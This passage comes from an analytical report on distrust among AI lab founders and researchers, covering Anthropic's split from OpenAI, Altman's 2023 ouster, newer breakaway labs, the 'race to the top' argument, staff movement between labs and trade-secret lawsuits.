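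In a July 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that the companies he had worked for told a story about doing good that helped them recruit, and that he had gradually realized "that story was not sincere." His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, pointed out that Amodei had seemed well placed to make OpenAI safer, since he had run the GPT-3 project and had at one point controlled half of the company's computing power. Amodei replied that training the models did not let him decide when to release them, how to govern the company or what it told the public. He said that working for a dishonest leader meant "just contributing to something bad."

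He was even blunter in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a June interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. He said that he and OpenAI's leaders had had valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave." Dishonesty made it hard to stay, he said, as did the feeling that people were "not in it for the reasons that they say." OpenAI could not have resolved this distrust of intentions through better safety research alone.

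Amodei may have become franker as he needed OpenAI's goodwill less, or six years of rivalry may have changed how he remembers events. The December 2017 email makes it unlikely that he invented his distrust afterward. The distrust has also become useful to Anthropic. According to To Vima, the company's internal brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Amodei has compared them with tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He also told colleagues that the lawsuit between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

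Altman has said less about the split. His main public reply came after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February 2026, when he accused the company of "doublespeak" and said that it "serves an expensive product to rich people," while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who could not pay. He was objecting more to elitism and hypocrisy than to danger. Brockman has a similar view of the feud's origins. In 2016 he argued with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later married Daniela, about whether AI developers should warn the whole American public of what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Years later, after Anthropic was founded, Brockman came to think this disagreement showed a basic difference between the two companies.

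### The removal of Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." It gave no examples. Sutskever, a board member who voted to remove him, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other, partly by failing to accept or reject Amodei's demands three years earlier. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

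The doubts extended to whether Altman should control AGI. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Sutskever said Altman was not the person "who should have the finger on the button." Much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked several of her stories with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

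After Microsoft offered Altman a job, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologized for his part in the removal. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had fired him had left the board. The directors could legally dismiss a leader they distrusted, but the researchers could keep working under him at Microsoft, which had enough money and chips to continue the work.

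During those five days the board also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Amodei in charge. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, says the directors considered the idea very briefly and that it infuriated many employees. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the board first asked Amodei to replace Altman, and he declined both that offer and the merger. Sutskever testified that he and other directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend, that Anthropic was excited about the proposal but raised practical obstacles, and that he did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered Helen Toner, another director, as the most supportive. Toner disputed his version on social media, as the Marketing AI Institute reported. The participants still disagreed about these basic facts two years later, which is a reason for caution about accounts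 of private conversations from 2017.

A merger would have turned two racing labs into one, much like the promise in OpenAI's charter. Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger and could give no reason except that he did not want it. He apparently did not trust Altman's main critic either.

A law firm later investigated Altman's removal for a committee of OpenAI's new board. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Altman was back in charge by then, so OpenAI had an interest in that finding. But the finding is consistent with Amodei's statement that disagreements over safety were not the decisive problem in his own departure.

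### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Musk registered X.AI as a company in Nevada on March 9, 2023. Two weeks later he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead. He had long feared Google, so distrust was clearly part of his motive. But xAI also gave him the control that OpenAI's other founders had refused him in 2017. Distrust of other people's control of AGI and a wish to control it himself would each explain why he founded xAI, so its founding is not evidence for one motive over the other.

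Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than people, and to sell nothing before then to avoid short-term commercial pressure. Under oath, Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He did not cite the distrust of Altman expressed in his memo. His stated motive is believable for a scientist of his record, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to be tactful. He also had doubts about finding a trustworthy leader at all. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will very probably be skilled at wielding power, so choosing between candidates will be like choosing between politicians.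 He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job.

Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, saying that she wanted time to explore on her own, and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She had doubted Altman and supplied much of the evidence against him, but she stayed for ten months after his return. The new lab focused on models that customers could adapt themselves, a commercial and technical choice that has little to do with Altman's character. It raised about $2 billion within months, at a valuation of $12 billion. Two members of its founding team, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026, so any distrust they had felt did not stop them from returning. Murati has a deciding vote on Thinking Machines' board, an arrangement that may have been influenced by seeing OpenAI's board fire its chief executive.

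Distrust therefore explains the founding of Anthropic better than that of the other labs. It is one of several likely motives for founding xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and probably a minor one for Thinking Machines.

### The race to the top

A researcher who distrusts his lab's leaders and thinks AI is dangerous could leave to work at a university or campaign for regulation, so distrust alone doesn't explain why he should build a rival lab. Amodei's argument for building one assumes that many companies and countries are able to build powerful AI. He argues that one company cannot stop it by staying out, but can change how carefully everybody builds it.

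In Amodei's description of how this should work, a careful lab publishes its safety methods so other labs can use them. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, and competitors who want those researchers adopt the same practices. Its published risk analyses help the public and governments oversee the industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, other companies "become much more interested." He says the aim is not to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He told Kantrowitz that it doesn't matter who wins either kind of race, because everyone loses in a race to the bottom and everyone wins in a race to the top.

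The argument is partly about how to manage rivals one doesn't trust. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei described a carrot and a stick. The carrot is that labs admire and imitate each other's work. The stick is that when most of the industry does the right thing, the remaining companies look bad unless they follow, which they often do "grudgingly." He wants the trustworthy labs to join together to put this pressure on the others. If this works, a lab leader's sincerity matters less, because a cynical one will adopt the same precautions to protect his company's reputation.

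In most formal models of the race, precautions only slow a team down, and a reputation for safety brings no benefit. That benefit is easy to add to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If reputation recovers a share b of the ground each team loses by taking precautions, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead rises from Δ/e to Δ/(e(1 − b)), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.4 and an enmity (e) of 0.8, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 33% if b is a quarter, and to zero if b is a half. Reputation helps most when the leader is well ahead. If the teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and they still abandon all precautions unless reputation recovers all the lost ground.

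Amodei also thinks the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, for a different reason: it can pull the others upward more strongly. He admits that this creates "a real tension," because "being ahead also accelerates the field." His own career illustrates this tension. He told Kantrowitz that his team had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models to do what people want, because it did not work on smaller models. The more capable models that this safety research required became the basis of ChatGPT.

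### Objections and replies

Every founder can argue that he should start a lab because he trusts himself more than his rivals. Musk and Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first, Amodei wanted an alternative to Altman, and Musk then wanted an alternative to all of them. If that argument justifies each new lab, distrust will keep producing competitors. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic could build AI safely. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." Nvidia then told Fortune (2025) that his lobbying for regulation was "not a 'race to the top.'" Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute, because it sells chips to many of the competing labs and Amodei wants to restrict its sales to China.

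Amodei can reply that an argument isn't wrong for everyone just because several people make it, and that outsiders can judge a lab by what it does. He can also point to rivals he trusts, such as Hassabis. He says he has known Hassabis for 15 years and that their labs "swap safety ideas all the time." But OpenAI exists largely because its founders feared Hassabis. Amodei knows him much better than Musk did, so his judgment is probably better, although Google has put $3 billion into Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Amodei is right about Hassabis, the founders of OpenAI, the first breakaway lab, misjudged their main rival, and later founders could do the same.

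A second objection is that every new lab adds a competitor to the race, even when it behaves well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. OpenAI, meanwhile, was considering releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Four people told Reuters, in an investigation carried by Daily Sabah, that Altman heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and larger technology companies scrapped their own plans in response. Anthropic had done nothing reckless, but the expectation that it would release a product was enough to hurry OpenAI.

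This is the clearest case of a breakaway lab speeding up the race, though it rests on anonymous memories of events more than three years earlier. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that OpenAI was going to release an assistant anyway, so the rumor only brought it forward by about four months, and that someone else's chatbot might have had the same effect. But four months is longer than the usual gap between leading American labs. OpenAI has since put pressure on Anthropic too. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them.

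The third objection is that commercial pressure changes founders. A frontier lab needs billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. In his 2020 memo, Amodei wanted a company that was only one-quarter market. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, which left each of its seven co-founders with a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Nobody could count on such success when they left OpenAI in 2020, so these fortunes are weak evidence of why they left. But the fortunes do give the founders a strong interest in believing that what is good for Anthropic is good for safety. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides the founders' thesis into two claims, that careful labs must stay at the frontier and that their competition will lead rivals to improve. He thinks the first claim is doing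 fine and the second is in trouble.

Amodei answers that Anthropic chose a business model that would not conflict with its values. It sells mainly to businesses, which he says want reliability and long relationships, whereas consumer products reward companies for holding people's attention. He also points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. It cut off access to its models in China, giving up several hundred million dollars, and withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was too good at finding security flaws. These are real sacrifices, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic can afford them more easily than one that is falling behind, so they are weaker evidence of how it would behave if it were losing.

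### What other labs copied

If the race to the top works, other labs should adopt Anthropic's practices after it introduces them, which outsiders can check. Amodei's main example is the responsible scaling policy, which sets out what dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei told Kantrowitz that people inside other companies were trying to put out such policies, and that Anthropic's example helped them persuade their bosses.

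The order and timing fit Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks. Anthropic may have supplied the model for a document that governments would have demanded anyway. That would still be useful, but a smaller effect than Amodei claims.

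His second example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In October 2023 Anthropic published influential results from sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's tangled internal activity into recognizable concepts. OpenAI published work using them in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large set of them that July. Imitation is more plausible here, since no government had asked for this research. But Anthropic did not introduce the field to its rivals. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had led interpretability research at OpenAI before the split, so OpenAI was partly returning to work it had lost when he left.

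The embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with employee-like access to a lab, may be a recent example. Anthropic committed to the idea in autumn 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

None of this shows that rivals would have been less careful if Amodei had stayed at OpenAI. Safety methods also spread before Anthropic existed. In June 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, jointly published the paper that established reinforcement learning from human feedback for complex tasks. Three months later Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. Researchers at the two labs had worked together on safety despite this distrust, without anyone having to found a third lab.

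## What staff moves and pay offers show

A researcher who distrusts his lab's leaders can usually join a rival lab rather than found a new one as Amodei did. Moves between labs therefore offer far more cases to study than the few foundings do, but they are harder to interpret because a move can bring more money, more computing power or a better job as well as a more trustworthy boss.

### Counting who leaves and who stays

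The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire took its data from Beacon, its database of more than 650 million people's careers. It explains in its method note how it measured retention, using public LinkedIn profiles that people write themselves, but not how it counted moves between labs or how many engineers moved. These omissions matter because the labs differ in size. Suppose OpenAI had 1,600 engineers and Anthropic 400, and 40 moved to Anthropic while 5 moved to OpenAI. Eight times as many people would have gone to Anthropic, but an OpenAI engineer would have been only twice as likely to switch (2.5% against 1.25%). SignalFire said some of the flow was to be expected because DeepMind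 has a "larger, tenured team," which suggests that it compared numbers of people without adjusting for size.

The firm manages about $3 billion, invests in companies that apply AI, and uses Beacon to help them recruit. Anthropic is not on the firm's list of notable investments, so the firm had no obvious stake in the result, though a striking ratio is good publicity for the database.

SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These people had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures predate Meta's recruiting drive. Anthropic and DeepMind have almost the same retention rate despite the lopsided flow of staff between them, which is possible because a lab can keep most of its staff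 and still lose many of the rest to one competitor.

SignalFire (2026) did not update the eight-to-one ratio in its next annual report. The best newer figures are from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published Zeki's analysis in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki relies on public information, as SignalFire does, and leaves out managers and executives. Both firms have compared each lab's hires with its departures. OODA Loop reported SignalFire's 2025 comparison.

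| Lab | SignalFire: engineers hired per engineer lost | Zeki: researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 1.17 | about 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Zeki's other three figures are for 2025. The two firms rank the labs in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. Some of that gap must come from differences in whom they count, and it is a good reason not to rely on any single ratio.

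A fast-growing company will also have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates roughly imply that for every 100 people at the start of a year, Anthropic would hire 159 and lose 7, while OpenAI would hire 118 and lose 21. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and lost the same 21, its ratio would have been about 8. Most of the difference between OpenAI's 5.7 and Anthropic's 22 therefore reflects fewer departures at Anthropic. But more than half of Anthropic's staff would have been there for less than a year, and new employees have had little time to become disillusioned or to earn their stock.

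DeepMind has changed the most, from about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 now. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that rivals were offering a lot of cash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic stock might soar when the companies went public. They also described sinking morale and frustration with Google's place in the race. One former engineer complained of joining a research lab and then having to build products for Google. They did not cite distrust of Hassabis, the fear that led to OpenAI's founding.

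### Meta's recruiting drive

Llama 4, Meta's newest model, disappointed Zuckerberg in the spring of 2025, and he decided to hire a new research team. He wrote to researchers himself and met candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. One researcher thought the message was a hoax and did not answer for days. On June 30, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and named eleven new hires, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

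Few of the sums are confirmed. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few leadership roles could command that much, and as a package rather than a signing bonus, which at least confirms that some offers were about that large. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office, said the report that they were getting $100 million signing bonuses was fake news. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. A year later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) put the offers to top researchers at several hundred million dollars each and sometimes more than $1 billion.

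The billion-dollar figure probably refers to Meta's reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that the offer might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description Meta called inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch refused it but joined Meta in October 2025 on undisclosed terms.

Meta's rivals responded mainly with money. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was adjusting its pay. In August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about a thousand researchers and engineers. Altman also appealed to staff's sense of purpose, writing to them that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He told Kantrowitz it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled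 colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick him. He also said Anthropic had lost fewer people than other labs.

There is no public count of how many recruits stayed. Business Insider, as cited by Gizmodo, reported that at least eight people had left the new organization two months into the drive, but some were longtime Meta employees rather than recruits. Ethan Knight left the core team within weeks. Meta said that two others, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had belonged only to the wider organization, a distinction The Decoder called "PR hair-splitting." The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven, threatened to return to OpenAI soon after arriving, and that Meta then made him the new lab's chief scientist. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of the prized recruits had left by August 2026, some for OpenAI. Tulloch left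 in September. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant.

Meta also tried to buy Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Neither deal went through, and Meta instead hired people from both, including Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross. By April 2026, five members of Thinking Machines' founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026).

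Zuckerberg's effort to hire staff from rival labs is the most expensive so far, and distrust seems to have had little to do with it. He was behind and wanted to catch up. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he feared what Altman or Murati would do with AGI, or that admiring them would have stopped him from recruiting their staff.

### Moves in 2026

The traffic continued through 2026, and it went in several directions.

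| When | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Barret Zoph and Luke Metz | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
| June | Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Gemini | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| June | John Jumper, Nobel laureate | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| July to August | Lilian Weng, co-founder | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
| August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Google | Discovery Loop |
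| August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta |
| November | Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code | Anthropic | OpenAI |

A large payment does not guarantee that a researcher will stay. In 2024 Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal with Shazeer's startup, Character.AI, largely to get him back, and he stayed for less than two years. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In *The AI talent war just escalated*, Lacsina treated Jumper's departure as a sign of fiercer competition for researchers.

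Cat Wu's move from Anthropic to OpenAI is the most prominent recent exception to the flow toward Anthropic. She had run product work on Claude Code, the programming tool that drove much of Anthropic's growth. OpenAI confirmed her appointment the day after news of her departure, according to 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). She said she respected OpenAI and mentioned its more than one billion users. Someone who builds products might well choose the larger audience, whatever she thinks of the two chief executives.

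### What a hire changes

A hire can affect the race by adding skill to the new lab, removing it from the old one, carrying knowledge between them, and signaling which lab researchers prefer. A hire may have some of these effects without the others. For example, an unknown engineer may know exactly why a rival's last training run failed, and a researcher whose best work is behind him may bring little besides prestige.

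Meta offers the best evidence that hiring adds skill. In April 2026 its new team released Muse Spark, which ranked among the top five models in tests by the research company Artificial Analysis, a clear recovery from Llama 4. But Meta had also greatly expanded its computing power, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the recruits. Meta's spending seems to have brought it near the leaders but not into the lead. In July, Kan and colleagues still wrote that the frontier increasingly felt like a race between OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

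It is harder to show that a departure slows the lab left behind. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind had a "net loss" of people who work on language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners in the past year. But a comparison of shares can't establish a net loss without the total numbers of leavers and joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, then for every 100 leavers it lost 19 of these specialists and gained 31, though the newcomers may be less experienced.

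Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects over the previous year. That reorganization may have done more than any rival to break up the AlphaFold team, and it may have made some members want to leave.

OpenAI lost seven of the researchers on Zuckerberg's list in June 2025 and released GPT-5 that August. The model was nearly finished when they left, so the departures came too late to do it much damage, and its release is little evidence of how later models fared. Departures are more likely to have harmed Thinking Machines, which lost most of its founding group before it was two years old. Axios noted that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, and that labs may have to pay repeatedly to hire or keep the same few researchers.

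Nobody appears to have publicly measured how much any lab slowed because of the people it lost. Doing so would require knowing what the lab would have achieved had they stayed, and the effect of departures is hard to isolate because they tend to coincide with reorganizations, new chips and new hires. Large labs may well lose weeks on particular projects without visibly delaying their releases. A lab with fifty researchers is less able to absorb such losses than one with thousands.

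Labs act as if staff carry valuable knowledge. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to stop competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's hiring figures got worse over the same period. If strict publication rules drive out researchers who want to publish, some of the knowledge will leave with them.

Hiring a researcher for his knowledge also affects the race differently from hiring him for his skill, because his old lab keeps the knowledge. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, hiring away 0.1 of the leader's capability raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. If the follower only copies what the leader knows, the lead shrinks half as much and the risk rises to 62.5%. The copied knowledge might also be about safety, which would make both labs more careful.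 For example, Chris Olah brought his interpretability experience from OpenAI to Anthropic.

The flow of researchers toward Anthropic may be a sign that they trust it, and they see things that outsiders do not. Some of those who stayed at Anthropic turned down very large offers from Meta, which is better evidence of belief in the mission than praise for it would be. However, a researcher who cared only about money might also have turned Meta down to keep Anthropic stock. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion when OODA Loop compared the labs' hiring in 2025, and about $1.27 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Ignoring new shares issued in between, stock worth $10 million would have grown to about $75 million.

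A source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new people coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work and want to earn what they can before it does. Others care most about computing power or the chance to pursue their own technical ideas. Counts of staff moves cannot separate distrust of a former boss from these other motives. The reasons people gave when they left are better evidence, and safety researchers have tended to give the most explicit ones.

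### Safety researchers

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," and that his team had struggled to get computing power for important research. OpenAI disbanded the team, and on May 28 Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same work.

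Leike's reasons for leaving OpenAI fit distrust better than money. He criticized the company in public, named a specific failing and went to a lab that let him continue the same research. He complained mostly about priorities, so OpenAI could in principle have answered him by giving the team its chips. That makes his case different from that of Amodei, who said that safety disagreements alone would not have made him leave.

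Later moves are more varied. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He left Anthropic after about six months and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic in January 2026. The next month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness work, which covers the most severe risks.

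Lilian Weng led safety systems at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines. She said that being a co-founder had taken a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information reported, according to Axios, that she is returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anyone counting moves by safety staff would have to decide whether to still include her.

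Silence from employees who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they trusted the company. Until then, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away stock that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox exposed it.

Whether it helps to gather safety researchers in one lab depends on what they do there. If they publish a better way to detect deception in models, every lab can use it, so it hardly matters where they work. It may even be best for them to work together, with plenty of chips and a sympathetic employer. But much safety work is specific to one lab, such as testing its next model or arguing in a meeting that the model should not be released yet. When the person doing this leaves, their work at the new employer does not replace the work they did at the old one.

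A simple example shows the tradeoff for local work. Suppose two labs each have 100 safety researchers and are equally likely to win the race. A lab with no safety researchers would run a 40% risk of disaster if it won, and every 50 researchers halve that risk. Each lab's risk is then 10%. If 50 researchers move from lab B to lab A, the risk falls to 5% at A but rises to 20% at B, so the overall risk rises to 12.5%. The move would lower the overall risk only if A's chance of winning were more than two-thirds. A lab's first safety researchers reduce its risk the most, so hiring them away from a careless lab is especially harmful.

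This result could change if Lab B hires replacements, as OpenAI did when it brought in Scandinaro. It could also change if the researcher's employer will not give him computing power, as Leike said of OpenAI. He then contributes much less than the example assumes, so the world loses little research when he leaves, though it still loses someone who knew enough to complain. Safety researchers also moved, with less notice, when Meta invested in Scale AI. Kan and colleagues wrote that Meta wanted the best people from Scale's safety, evaluations and alignment lab as well as Wang. If they kept working on safety at Meta, which was trying to catch up, the example suggests that they could do more good there than at a lab that already had many safety researchers.

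### Telling a rival why it lost

Amodei asks recruits to explain their decision to the companies they rejected, in order to turn hiring into pressure for safety. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that the messages work "almost without fail." He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He does not name a practice, a company or a recruit.

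No independent evidence confirms that the messages worked, though it would not be hard to find if the labs were willing to look. A rival could publish its records of why candidates turned it down, or one of its former executives could describe a policy it adopted to win candidates back.

The method also depends on why people choose Anthropic. SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to flexible working, researchers' autonomy, the absence of office politics over titles, and Claude's popularity among developers, but did not mention safety. If a recruit tells Google that he preferred Anthropic because he would not have to become a manager, Google may change its career ladder but not its safety testing. A recruit who joined for the stock would have even less useful feedback to give.

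Rivals that lost staff to Meta mostly responded by paying more. People who leave over safety may have more influence. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee on the day Leike announced his new job. OpenAI had also faced nearly two weeks of public criticism by then, so it is unclear how much the loss of staff contributed. If it did contribute, it was through an open protest by someone OpenAI had valued, which puts much more pressure on a lab than a private note from a candidate it never hired.

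### Pay, non-competes and trade-secret suits

Labs try to keep their people with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes" (Fortune, 2025). Recruiting has also become a large operation. SignalFire reports that 9.2% of employees at six frontier labs work in human resources or recruiting, a higher share than at the big technology companies. A raise can help a lab keep someone who has an outside offer, but rivals can then respond with a higher one.

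A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for some time. California refuses to enforce such clauses, so they don't bind most staff at American labs. British courts may enforce them if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest, and DeepMind is based in London. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some DeepMind employees in Britain had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. DeepMind kept paying them during that period. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said that people there were writing to him in despair about how to escape, and urged others not to sign. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and it used non-competes selectively.

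Labs lead one another by only a few months, so a year's wait makes much of what a researcher knows about current models obsolete, though it does less harm to his skills. The noncompete clause weakens the rival by delaying his arrival, but DeepMind still loses him. If he works on safety, nobody benefits from his work for that year. The clause also hasn't stopped people from leaving. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen a long way, though it might have fallen further without the clause.

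American labs that want to stop a rival from using what their former staff know have to sue over trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees to obtain source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time."

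The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in some training methods and therefore wanted the secrets of xAI's Grok 4 model. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a court could not infer from such questions that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Its lawyers added that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent." xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

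xAI did better against Li himself. In its separate suit, a court issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI was likely to succeed, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Li denies wrongdoing. Suing one engineer may deter others more than suing OpenAI does, because few individuals can afford a long case against a company that size.

The dismissal meant the court never had to decide whether OpenAI had used any of xAI's secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines how anyone could prove that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model, especially before the accused company has to hand over documents. The same difficulty makes it hard to measure how much knowledge staff take to a new employer, so a loss in court doesn't show that they took nothing useful.

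Apple brought a broader case in July 2026, over OpenAI's planned consumer devices. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple accuses Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of using confidential codenames in recruiting and of telling interviewers to have candidates bring in Apple parts, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they took confidential documents and it was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). A lab there can therefore lawfully try to weaken a rival by hiring its researchers, as long as they don't take confidential documents with them.

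## Lawsuits, public campaigns and access bans aimed at rivals

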